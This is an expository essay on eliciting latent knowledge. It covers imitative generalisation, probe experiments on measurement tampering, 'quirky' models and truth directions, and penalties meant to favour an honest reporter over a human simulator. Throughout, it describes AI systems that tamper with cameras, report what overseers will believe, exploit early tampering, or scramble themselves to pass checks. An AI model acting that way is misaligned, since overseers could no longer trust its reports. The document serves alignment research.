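If gradient descent learns more cheaply than science does, people could use it to improve their own world model. This is the idea of *imitative generalisation*. It considers many possible changes to the human Bayes net and trains a model to predict what forecasts people would make, with AI assistance, after adopting each one. It then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty on changes that people find improbable. In simplified form, the search maximises this score over changes c:

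```
score(c) = log P(c) + sum over videos of log P(video | c)
```

Here P(c) is the probability people give the change before seeing the data, and P(video | c) is the probability they would give a video after adopting the change. The hope is that the winning change adds, for example, an account of transistors and leaves the parts of the net about diamonds and robbers unchanged. People could then use the improved net to operate the vault and label what happened. Since the search has the same computing budget as the predictor's training, it should find a model about as good as the predictor's.

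But the sum in this score rewards only forecasts of the video. Christiano and colleagues point out that the best net may drop "diamond" and "robber" in favour of variables that predict better. It may also keep a node called "diamond" but use it for something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted such a net could forecast the footage very well but would have no clear way to label anything else.

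That brings back the pointers problem. People are now in the position of de Blanc's agent, whose goal became undefined when the agent replaced its model of physics. Up to this point, the labellers had a concept of the diamond and lacked only some facts about what had happened to it. With imitative generalisation, they can have all the predictor's knowledge but no longer know what counts as a diamond in it. They must then find which function of the new variables corresponds to "diamond" in their old model. Wentworth asked for this correspondence, and the reporter was supposed to learn it.

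Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that the search will succeed. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, a computer fast enough to run it, and the program that turns the simulation into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules themselves. With the code, they could watch it produce scenes they recognise and perhaps work out within a few years which parts of the simulation are chairs and people, since the right answer might be obvious once they saw it.

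To train a reporter on this basis, however, someone has to specify how people would recognise the right correspondence in any net they are given. If people search for a reporter only by checking whether its answers look right, they may find the human simulator again. Christiano and colleagues call this being back to square one.

It is an open question how often real systems would present this difficulty. In the standard example of atoms and solid objects, Christiano and colleagues expect translation to be relatively easy, because scientists could track how the atoms make up the objects and might even do so better than gradient descent. The counterexample is strongest for the messy mismatches between the two world models that worry ARC most.

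### Variants from the contest

Some contest entries proposed extrapolating from weaker evaluators to better ones. Let H(1), H(2) and so on be a series of evaluators, each more careful than the last or given more time for scientific inquiry, whose judgements eventually become correct. Developers train the reporter on the first N evaluators and hope that it generalises to the end of the series. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might instead learn to simulate some later evaluator H(M), which could be simpler and faster than translating. If H(M) still misses some kinds of tampering, the reporter will miss them too.

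A builder can respond by tagging each label with the number of the evaluator who gave it. A reporter that always simulated H(M) would then fail to reproduce the mistakes of earlier evaluators. But the easiest way to fit the tagged labels is probably to model how the training data for each number was produced. If asked about evaluator one million, such a reporter would look for the most likely way that number got into the data, which might be that somebody entered it by accident.

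Another group of entries proposed training in simulated worlds, where the designers know where the diamond is. The Alignment Research Center doubted that anyone could build enough sufficiently realistic simulations. A predictor trained only on simulations would probably be worse than one trained on the real world. If developers trained it on both, the reporter might translate in the simulations and simulate people everywhere else. AI could learn to generate more realistic simulations, but then people would need a solution to ELK to learn what was happening inside the simulator.

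Masking random parts of the input during training was meant to make it harder for the human simulator to predict a person's answer, because the mask may hide the one clue the person used to work out what really happened. ARC replied that the simulator could still give the best answer possible under this uncertainty. It could also use the fact that a question enters the training set only if a person was confident of the answer.

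### Why a few wrong labels matter

The arguments so far assume that every label is correct. Random labeling errors do little harm, since neither reporter could predict them. Systematic errors, which follow from how people understand what they see, do more harm because the human simulator will make them too.

Suppose that misleading footage caused ten of a million labels to be wrong. The simulator matches all ten and the translator matches none, so the simulator has the lower loss. Now suppose that training also penalises the simulator by as much as fifty errors would. The translator then has the lower loss if ten labels are wrong, but not if a hundred are. Christiano and colleagues call this allowance the margin of error, and it explains why they set wrong labels aside for most of their analysis. If training doesn't favour the translator on perfect data, the margin is zero, and nobody can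 say how careful the labellers would need to be.

They suggest several ways to stay within the margin once there is one. The first is to stop requiring the reporter to match human answers exactly. The training procedure instead generates an alternative to each of the reporter's answers and penalizes the reporter only if a person is sure that its answer is worse than the alternative. It should then almost never penalize an honest answer. This works badly when the answers are probabilities, because even if the diamond stayed, a person can't be sure that 10% was a worse answer than 90% for the chance of its staying. The reporter can avoid this problem by answering questions about one definite situation sampled from the predictor's distribution.

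A second AI could also act as a critic and point out how a label might be wrong. This would often leave people unsure, and they would then give no label. That is acceptable as long as enough cases remain where people are very confident, with perhaps one error in a billion if training needs a billion labels. Christiano and colleagues consider this attainable, because an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will believe should easily spot where the two differ. The critic looks like the doubtful part of the plan, though, because an AI that reliably points out what people have missed is already doing some of what ELK is meant to achieve.

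Another option is to use a training method that needs fewer labels. A method that learns from 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But some ways of reducing the number of labels could backfire. For example, if the reporter learns faster by sharing parameters with the predictor, it may pick up the predictor's model of people and become a simulator more easily.

Finally, people could recheck the labels that matter most. If a handful of labels determines which reporter training produces, each of them has an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers to disputed questions. Influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example changes a model, might find these labels.

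### The vault as a computer program

Researchers began to test these ideas on language models in 2023. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) imitates the SmartVault most closely. Its vault is a short Python program containing a list with a "Diamond" object in it. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and then three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a rock of the same hardness remains and other code has already replaced the shine reading and the description with fixed values.

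The predictor is a language model trained to predict the measurements. Its training data include 5,000 trusted programs, built from 29 simple templates for actions that never lead to tampering. On these programs, "the diamond is there" and "all three measurements will be positive" always give the same label. Another 20,000 programs are untrusted and use 76 harder templates as well as the simple ones. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, every measurement is positive although the diamond is gone. The detection methods have access to the measurements for the untrusted programs, but not to whether the diamond is there.

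Roger and colleagues measured success by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Four techniques beat the simple baselines, including simply training on the trusted programs. It is less clear how close they came to the ceiling, set by a probe trained on the true labels, because the paper describes them as close to it in one place and not close in another.

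One of the more successful techniques trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, on programs whose measurements disagree. If the vault seems hard enough but not shiny enough, something like tampering has probably happened, so a probe trained to recognise these half-successful attempts may also recognise complete ones. This technique did best on a second dataset, in which GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target that sometimes fools its auditor, for example with a fake version of the bank's website. It was still far from perfect. Probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than guessing, because some feature that separated the easy cases was reversed on the hard ones.

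In a third dataset, the task was to tell whether a function that passes all its tests is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No technique came near the ceiling, and the simple baselines did better than the more elaborate methods. But the predictor was poor at predicting test results, with an AUROC of 0.77, so it may not have represented which functions were wrong, leaving the methods nothing to extract.

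Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into these datasets by hand instead of training an AI to tamper. Their techniques worked best on the diamond programs, which the researchers rated the least realistic of the four datasets.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that sometimes give a wrong answer despite having learned the right one. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it mentions "Bob". When an addition prompt mentions Bob, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 31 + 24 = 65. Other mistakes were more natural, such as taking the most populous city in a region for its capital. Fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 tasks produced 96 of these "quirky" models.

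Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results to get a score. In the main experiment, they trained each probe only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of the dataset. The rules "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to say" fit this training data equally well. They tested the probe on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter, where the two rules give different answers.

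On average over models and tasks, the best kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes would have scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. Mallen and colleagues report the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

```
recovered = (probe - floor) / (ceiling - floor)
```

The probe recovered 75% of the gap, and 89% when it had to transfer from Alice to Bob without a change in difficulty. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between tasks. The same kind of probe recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on a set of school science questions.

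This result counts against the fear that training must find the wrong reporter, because the probes had an equally good alternative and mostly did not learn it. But this held mainly in the networks' middle layers. In later layers, some probes followed what the model was going to say, and their scores on Alice's questions gave little warning of this. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on its own task as at the best layer. They chose this rule partly because they had seen that middle layers generalise better, which they could not have seen without answers to the hard questions. Probes trained without labels rarely followed Bob, but they were less accurate overall.

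### Easy-to-hard tests in 2025 and 2026

Later results have been both more and less encouraging than those from the quirky models. Probes seem to generalize better in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes generalized to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, an early open model from Meta, but on all six in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The criterion was lenient, however, since any AUROC above 0.5, the level of chance, counted as a success.

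Moving to a different kind of task is harder. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally fail on new tasks, and that probes trained on different tasks mostly find dissimilar directions in the network's activations. If so, a model may have no single variable for "true" that a probe trained on easy questions could find.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varied the difficulty of statements while keeping their subject fixed. The simplest statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France". Harder ones asked the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to check how many cities in a list belong to a country. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which the model can compare directly without counting, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model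 did contain the information that the first probe failed to detect.

They also found that some probes learned the wrong feature. In some early layers, a probe was almost perfect on plain statements but almost always wrong on the same kind of statement with "not" in it. It had learned something tied to the form of the sentence. This problem went away in the middle layers.

The arithmetic results from Poulis and colleagues are harder to interpret. Probes trained on one-step sums did worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step sums. But with one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-step sums scored only 0.59 on them, so the model may never have computed the answers. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, and they tested only models with two to nine billion parameters.

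Difficulty also depends on who is answering. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the examples in six datasets by how thousands of language models performed on them, without using human judgments of difficulty. Neither training on easy examples nor training on hard ones consistently improved performance across the full range. This ranking does not capture the cases that matter most for ELK, because they are easy for the model and hard for people.

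The most direct test of the ELK worry is to make something else in the data stand out more than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. They added a line to the prompt in which a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suspect that somebody's opinion is a more prominent feature to a language model than punctuation.

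In another of their tests, the statements came from a fact-checking website and had both an accuracy label and a political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched the political leaning better than the accuracy label. This included a probe trained with correct labels on the easy task of saying whether one number is larger than another. The same kind of probe did surprisingly well at separating malicious computer commands from safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 in the 8B version.

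*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found problems with opinions. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model says something false to please the user. Transfer was much better in base models, before the further training that turns them into chat assistants. The failure on sycophancy is worrying for ELK, because sycophancy is the everyday case in which what a person believes differs from what is true.

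### When people can still check the hard questions

In all these experiments, the researchers had the answers to the hard questions but withheld them from the probe during training. Mallen and colleagues explain that if they had used questions that human experts can't answer, they couldn't have checked the probes' answers. Experiments of this kind therefore train a method only on easy or weak labels, then test it against good ones.

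Passing such a test rules out some bad reporters. A probe that gets Bob's hard questions right has not learned to copy Bob. But careful enough inference in the human model will also reach any answer that people can check. The observer who thinks of all hundred flaws in the camera would pass all of these tests, and so would a simulator of a sufficiently late evaluator in the contest entrants' series. A high score doesn't distinguish such a reporter from a direct translator, because their answers differ only on questions beyond human understanding.

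The tests also leave out the ontology mismatch. Capitals, sums and political leanings are human concepts, and the models learned about them from text that people wrote, so they very likely have variables resembling these concepts. A good result shows that a probe can pick out such a variable from competing ones. That is useful, but it gives little evidence about how a probe would perform on a predictor that has no variable corresponding to "diamond".

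Failures are more informative than successes, provided the model knew the answer. The two-city probe failed on five-city lists, although another probe could read the answer from the same activations. A method that fails under those conditions gives no reason to trust it where nobody can check its answers. Mallen and colleagues note that an imperfect probe can still be useful, even if it is no more accurate than the model's own answers or the human labels, as long as it makes different mistakes.

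It is hard to tell whether it does. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. No one would have labels from the real cases to test the method on, so an inadequate method could seem adequate until it failed catastrophically.

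## Penalties on the reporter's complexity, running time and inputs

When the translator and the simulator give the same training answers, the only differences left are in how they compute them. Developers can measure a reporter's size, its running time and which parts of the predictor it reads. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a *regulariser*, a penalty added to the training loss, that would count against some feature of the simulator. All their versions have the same form:

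```
total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty
```

The answer loss measures how badly the reporter's answers fit the labels, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have an answer loss of zero, so the one with the smaller penalty has the smaller total loss for any positive λ. With λ at 0.1, the value in ARC's sample code, penalties of 3 for the translator and 5 for the simulator give total losses of 0.3 and 0.5. The gap of 0.2 is the margin of error for systematic labelling mistakes, described in the previous section.

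The translator must also score better than every bad reporter that fits the labels, not only the plain human simulator. Most of the breaker's replies to these penalties are simulators with an extra trick that adds a smaller penalty than translating would.

### Size

A reporter that simulates a person must contain that person's whole model of the world, including how its concepts relate, and a procedure for doing inference in it. A translator only needs to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. The translator should therefore be the shorter program, so the builder penalises complexity. In ARC's code, the penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Christiano and colleagues expected one counterexample to defeat essentially all such measures.

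The builder can widen the gap in complexity between the translator and the simulator by training a separate reporter for each type of question, or even for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator then has to define only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the whole human model to answer well. One trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful because developers could require a general reporter to give the same answers.

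The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human model, but the translator may have to grow, with no obvious limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator can use a fairly short definition of a person. It needs a longer one if the predictor represents molecules, and longer ones still for atoms and for fields. Eventually the definition may take up more space than a complete human model of the world.

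Christiano and colleagues did not find this example realistic, and they noted that the layers could not go on forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they thought other mismatches could have the same effect. They considered it plausible that a correct translation would be quite complex even for the neural networks of 2021.

### The crossover in the Game of Life

ARC's Game of Life example allows a more exact comparison of the translator and the simulator. In it, the predictor tracks cells, while people see only counts of live cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that most of the code in both reporters is short. The exceptions are the part of the translator that stores the exact pattern of cells for each object, and the part of the simulator that stores people's rules for how objects move, collide and decay.

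Suppose the objects people know are much larger than gliders. A pattern with twice as many cells takes twice as much space to store, but the human rules grow more slowly, because a rule like "moves diagonally at speed one" is equally short for large and small objects.

To see where the two sizes cross, suppose there are five kinds of object, each with a pattern of n cells, and the translator stores one bit per cell, so it needs 5n bits. Suppose also that the simulator needs 10,000 bits for the human rules and the inference procedure, plus about log₂ n bits per object to record the object's size, since the number n has about that many binary digits.

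| Cells per object | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 10,033 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,050 |
| 2,011 | 10,055 | 10,055 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,066 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 10,100 |

A complexity penalty selects the translator in the rows above the middle one and the simulator in the rows below it. If the reporter only has to answer questions about one kind of object, the translator needs n bits instead of 5n, and the crossover moves to just over 10,000 cells. Narrowing the question therefore helps, but the penalty still selects the simulator if the object is large enough. The argument requires intricate patterns, since a short program could describe a huge checkerboard.

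The translator's running time also grows in proportion to n, because it has to compare every cell of a pattern with the grid. Christiano and colleagues assume that people in a world of larger objects would make coarser observations, so human inference would slow down only gradually. They also assume that the simulator can extract the counts with little computation. This is plausible even though counting live cells means looking at all of them, because the predictor has to compute the counts anyway to forecast them.

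This counterexample needs only a large predictor without short definitions of human concepts, but we can't infer from it how large the predictor must be. As a caricature, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that works for Bayes nets of up to 10⁹ parameters might work for messy real networks of up to 10¹², because most of a real network's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. A complexity penalty might therefore be useful for quite a while. The linear probes that mostly avoided Bob's mistakes were in effect under a severe complexity limit, but a short translation probably existed in those models, which were trained on human text.

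### Running time

The simulator has to run inference through the human net to find out whether a person would believe the diamond is in the room. The predictor has already done its own inference, so the translator may only have to look up the result. The builder can therefore penalise or cap the time a reporter takes to answer.

A large predictor also causes problems for a penalty on running time. If its net has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to visit a great many of them to answer almost any question, which is slow even if each visit takes little work. If the simulator always took the same time, the breaker would win. But the simulator that remains after training on operators' labels has to search for whatever trick the operator used, and harder tricks take longer to find. The translator can reuse the predictor's search. As predictors become more capable, the time this saves may grow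 along with the time translation takes.

In the earlier example of the camera with a hundred software flaws, suppose that checking for one flaw takes 10,000 steps, while translating takes 10 million because the predictor is so large. If operators exploit one flaw at a time, the simulator can check all hundred in a million steps, a tenth of what the translator needs. If each plan combines two flaws, the simulator has to check 4,950 pairs, which takes 49.5 million steps, almost five times as many as translating. The breaker might reply with a shortcut, such as checking separately for the traces each flaw leaves, which would bring the simulator back down to a million steps.

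Christiano and colleagues object that inference on the training cases may not be hard enough. Even a case the simulator fails on, such as the operator's encrypted message, may not help the builder. The predictor can forecast footage of the encrypted text without decoding it, so the translator has no decoded message to look up and fails too. The builder needs cases that the predictor has already worked out and an operator can label, but that take a long time to work out from the video. Even then, translation has to save more time than any other change to the simulator would.

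*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* leaves this question open. It expresses "much more hope" here than for its earlier counterexamples, because a cleverly designed dataset might give the translator a large enough advantage, but it offers no good method for making one.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was more sceptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). A speed prior is a preference for fast programs that applies before any training data is considered. Hubinger argued that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table that stores every training answer, which is very fast but useless on new questions. The builder must also penalise size to exclude the table. The earlier counterexample then applies again, because the translator may be so much larger than the simulator that the size penalty outweighs the translator's advantage in speed. Hubinger had found many extra terms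 that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without a preference for simplicity.

A reader replied that a lookup table isn't always fastest. If speed means circuit depth (the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence), the depth of a table with n entries grows with log n, while a function that reads only the last digit of its input has constant depth. This is correct but probably doesn't matter much, since few realistic tasks need so little depth.

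Hubinger thought the total number of gates might be a better measure, because it limits both a program's size and the work it does, without anyone having to choose how to balance the two. It was unclear whether this built-in balance would favour the translator, but Hubinger had no strong reason to think it wouldn't.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* also describes how a preference for speed can harm an otherwise promising model. Suppose a model learns to predict balls bouncing in a box, and in the training data the balls mostly hit their close neighbours. The fastest program that is accurate on this data checks only for those collisions and fails once the balls mix. A translator trained for speed might likewise skip any part of the predictor that never mattered in training, including the part that would reveal a new kind of theft. More varied training data should reduce this risk.

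### Reading the predictor early

Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor produces the forecast video last, since no further computation is needed after that. The human simulator depends on that video, while the translator should be able to use earlier variables that describe the diamond itself. The builder therefore lets the reporter choose which activations to read and penalizes it for all the computation needed to produce them. Christiano and colleagues compare this to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a network and preferring the heads on early layers.

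The penalty also has to include the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could avoid almost all of it by reading only the predictor's inputs and recomputing everything else. In ARC's code, the reporter receives the inputs and random numbers from which the predictor produced its state z, but not z itself, and is penalized for the time it takes to recompute whatever it needs. The penalty is then automatically larger for later variables, because the reporter has to compute the earlier ones first.

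Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and long afterwards the screen rips. Suppose also that the predictor simulates 100 moments, using a million steps for each, and that the theft happens at moment 60. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone after 60 million steps. The simulator has to continue to moment 100, because a clue that people would notice could appear in the video at any point until then.

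A hybrid reporter can defeat a penalty on running time. If each further moment takes a lot of computation, a reporter can save time by looking for any reason to stop early. An honest reporter answers "yes" once it has good evidence that the diamond will be in the room. The hybrid answers "yes" once it has good evidence that either the diamond will be in the room or people will believe that it is. This extra stopping rule causes no errors in training, where people's beliefs are correct. If the rule ever saves time in training, the penalty favours the hybrid over the honest reporter.

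Suppose a very competent robber tampers with the camera at moment 10 so that it will keep showing the diamond whatever happens. The robber will carry out the theft later, but only if it can go undetected. At moment 10, nobody can tell whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people won't believe it did. The hybrid can therefore report after 10 million steps that the diamond is safe, while the translator has to continue to moment 60 to determine whether the theft happens.

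Such robberies might be very rare, but their rarity is not very reassuring because the vault searches for plans whose results seem good. Christiano and colleagues point out that the vault might tamper in this way itself if the reporter catches every other kind of tampering.

This counterexample needs a large predictor and some training cases where the shortcut saves time. A harmless case is enough, such as a camera that freezes on its last picture while the diamond stays in place. A builder might try to keep such cases out of the training set, but would have to anticipate every way in which people's beliefs could become predictable before the facts do.

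The hybrid still has to do some real translation to recognise the ordinary cases where the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties could make the typical bad reporter one that uses a direct translator and various shortcuts. Developers could then try to separate the translator from the shortcuts by imitative generalisation, in which people adopt whatever information improves their predictions. AI-assisted people would answer the training questions under the same penalties, and a search would find the information that helps them most. If that information turned out to be a translator and a list of shortcuts, the same people could later use the translator and ignore the shortcuts. Learning all this in a form that people can use may take considerably more resources than training the bad reporter directly.

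### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. To tell whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether node 38 equals node 187, which would be meaningless in a predictor that arranged its nodes differently. The simulator only needs to find the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with. Roughly, a reporter works well with a predictor if its answers look plausible to people given the predicted video.

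The base-2 logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with is the number of bits needed to identify its predictor once the reporter is known. Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible predictors. If the translator works with only 2²⁰⁰ of them, someone who has the translator needs 200 more bits to identify the predictor. If the simulator works with 2⁹⁰⁰, someone who has the simulator needs 900 more. The translator's generality penalty is therefore 700 bits lower, so under a combined penalty on size and generality, the translator has the lower total if it is less than 700 bits longer than the simulator.

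A simulator can avoid the penalty for generality by memorising its predictor and answering nonsense when attached to any other. Checking which predictor it is attached to takes hardly any time, because the reporter can compare one random part of the predictor with its memory before each question. Memorising the predictor takes 1,000 bits, so the penalty can disadvantage the simulator by at most about 1,000 bits. A translator that is longer than the simulator by more than that still scores worse.

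The penalty therefore fails when a predictor is short to describe but translating it takes a long program. This could be true of a model of low-level physics, which has an enormous number of nodes that all follow the same few laws. It could also be true of the Game of Life predictor, because its rules fit in one sentence even if the objects people care about have a million cells each.

It is less clear whether a realistic predictor could be so short, because it would also need to specify how the world might start out, including the arrangements of atoms that make up people. That specification would contain everything the predictor knows about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, though they do not consider the question completely settled. The simulator describes how people answer questions just as fully as the translator does, so it should get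 equal credit for that part of the predictor.

There are also easier ways to cheat on the version that Christiano and colleagues wrote as code. It estimates how many predictors a reporter works with by training the simplest possible substitute predictor that is still consistent with the reporter. The penalty is the difference in complexity between the real predictor and the substitute. A simulator could store the real predictor's complexity as a single number and answer nonsense when attached to anything simpler. No simpler substitute would then be consistent with it, and the penalty would disappear. They mention that a reporter could also make the search for a substitute too difficult to carry out. They suggest measuring how much the reporter helps to compress each step of the predictor's training instead of the final result, but do not give a working version.

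Despite these problems, they thought the penalty had significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they considered the typical case.

### Penalties from the contest

Entrants in the 2022 contest proposed penalties on several other features of the reporter. Some proposals rewarded answers that vary with the predictor's state, because the simulator always gives the same answer when the footage is the same. The Alignment Research Center replied that where people would be unsure what had happened, a simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities, then answer as if it were true. Its answers would vary without revealing more about the diamond.

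Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter's answers should change continuously. Suppose that ten robbers each put up a screen showing a picture of the room. The first takes a second to do it, the next half a second, and so on, until the tenth takes about two thousandths of a second, which fits entirely between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly identical, and the translator gives nearly identical answers about them. The simulator reports that the diamond is missing in the first nine robberies but safe in the tenth. Training could therefore penalize the reporter whenever two inputs produce similar activations in the predictor but very different answers from the reporter.

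A penalty on discontinuity relies on similar activations representing similar situations. A predictor might instead store its knowledge as sentences, in which a small change, such as adding the word "not", can greatly alter the meaning. The translator's answers would then be highly discontinuous, and the simulator might incur a smaller penalty. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation might not help, because the world itself can change abruptly. For example, a slight increase in a ball's momentum may determine whether it clears a ridge, and therefore where it is a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had not found any definition of continuity that reliably favoured the translator.

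Six prize-winning entries penalised the reporter for depending on too many parts of the predictor. The hybrid that exploits early tampering also defeats this penalty if the reporter can choose what to read in each case, because a few activations may be enough to determine what people will believe but not what is true. Some entries trained a second model to reconstruct the observations from whatever the reporter had read and penalised the reporter when the reconstruction succeeded, but this approach has the same weakness.

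A builder could instead choose a small, fixed set of activations for each question. This might work in the Game of Life, where the facts about a place are stored in the cells around it. But a predictor that keeps a running list of claims may store a fact in a different position each time, depending on which other claims it recorded first. The fixed set would then often contain nothing useful to the translator.

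The remaining option is to give many reporters random subsets of the activations and hope that some subsets are enough for translating but not for simulating. Suppose that the translator needs 10,000 particular activations and the simulator needs ten others. If the builder drops each activation with a probability of one in 10,000, the translator has everything it needs in about 37% of the subsets. The simulator lacks something it needs in only about one in a thousand of those. Dropping more activations mostly disables the translator. The outcome depends on the ratio between the numbers of activations the two need, and the Alignment Research Center did not think that cleverer patterns of dropping would change the basic problem.

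Another group of entries looked for signs of a human model inside the reporter. For example, a second model might read the reporter's activations and try to predict human behaviour, or developers might measure how much they would have to change the reporter to make it predict people well. The test has to cover something other than the training answers, since both reporters predict those. It could use questions people are unsure about, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

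The breaker responds with an obfuscated simulator, a program that gives the same answers as the original but is too scrambled to adapt easily to another task. Cryptographers think it plausible that a very strong form of scrambling exists, and the Alignment Research Center argued that much simpler forms would defeat each of the proposals. If unscrambling the reporter is harder than learning to predict people from scratch, having the reporter doesn't help with the test, so the reporter passes. Scrambling also defeats an extension of the previous penalty to reporters that could easily be adapted to many predictors. Scrambling makes a program more complex and slower, so this counterexample works only if simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating to begin with. It is also unclear how likely gradient descent is to find a scrambled program, though the penalty would favor one.

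### A sequence of reporters

Developers could train a series of predictors M₁, M₂ and so on, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each, rather than training one reporter for an alien predictor. They would penalise the difference between each reporter and the one before it. If the first predictor is simple enough, translating may be the simplest or fastest way to answer, so the first reporter should be a translator. Switching from a translator to a simulator incurs at least some fixed penalty, because the reporter has to acquire a whole human model at once. If every step between predictors is small enough, updating the translator should always incur a smaller penalty than switching.

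The Alignment Research Center related this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that if a system learns to be honest early in training, small updates will be enough to keep it honest. Three entries of this kind won prizes.

The objection is that there may be completely different ways of predicting the same world, with no useful intermediates between them. The Game of Life example has two such modes of prediction, one tracking cells and the other tracking objects such as gliders. A predictor that starts with objects might add a model of cells by averaging the two models' forecasts, giving the cell model a weight of only 1% at first. The predictor then changes smoothly, but a translator can't interpret the new mode at all until it has a complete set of cell patterns.

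In the earlier example with 10,000 cells per object, those patterns take 50,000 bits, while a simulator takes about 10,000. Keeping the translator for the old mode and adding a simulator for the new one therefore adds fewer bits. This reporter translates some facts and simulates people's beliefs about other facts, depending on how the predictor stores them. As the predictor relies more on cells, the simulator produces more of the reporter's answers.

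A builder might reply that a predictor with two modes would learn to convert between them. If it tracked gliders in quiet regions and cells in important ones, it would need to know which cells make up a glider. The reporter could reuse that knowledge instead of learning the patterns itself. For its counterexample to work, the Alignment Research Center has to assume that learning the conversion improves the forecasts less than using the same number of bits for the cell model would. That could be true of some predictors, but it is a much more specific assumption than that the predictor is large. In human science, at least, people have often found it useful to know how a new theory describes an old theory's objects.

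### How much the counterexamples assume

The table lists what each counterexample requires, apart from the general rule that a method must work on any predictor that could exist.

| What the penalty counts against | Reporter that defeats it | What the counterexample assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Plain simulator | A large predictor with no short definitions of human concepts |
| Running time | Simulator with good enough inference | A large predictor, and training cases on which human inference is cheap |
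| Reading late variables | Hybrid that stops once people's beliefs are settled | A large predictor, and training cases where stopping early saves time |
| Working with many predictors | Simulator that checks its predictor | A predictor that is short to describe but long to translate |
| Abrupt changes in answers | Plain simulator | Similar activations can stand for very different situations |
| Reading many activations | The same hybrid | Facts have no fixed place in the predictor, so the reporter must choose what to read |
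| Resembling a model of people | Obfuscated simulator | Simulating stays cheaper than translating even after scrambling |
| Changing much from the last reporter | Part translator, part simulator | Separate modes of prediction, with no cheap conversion between them |

The case against the size penalty is the strongest, since it requires only a large and awkward predictor. The case against the running-time penalty is the weakest, because it depends on a dataset that the builder is free to improve. Several of the other cases assume that simulating people is much simpler or faster than translating, so they are not independent. If translation in real networks turned out to be short and quick, most of them would fail, while a single network with a very long translation would make all of them more credible. Developers might therefore learn more from measuring how complex translation is in real networks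 than from inventing further penalties.

The penalties could still be useful in practice even though they fail in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues wrote that if they were handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties. These would include a penalty on late variables and another that favors small, fast reporters that work with many predictors. They would add the strongest available checks that compare answers across inputs, and training cases that are as hard as possible for a simulator but easy for someone who knows what happened. They would treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering.

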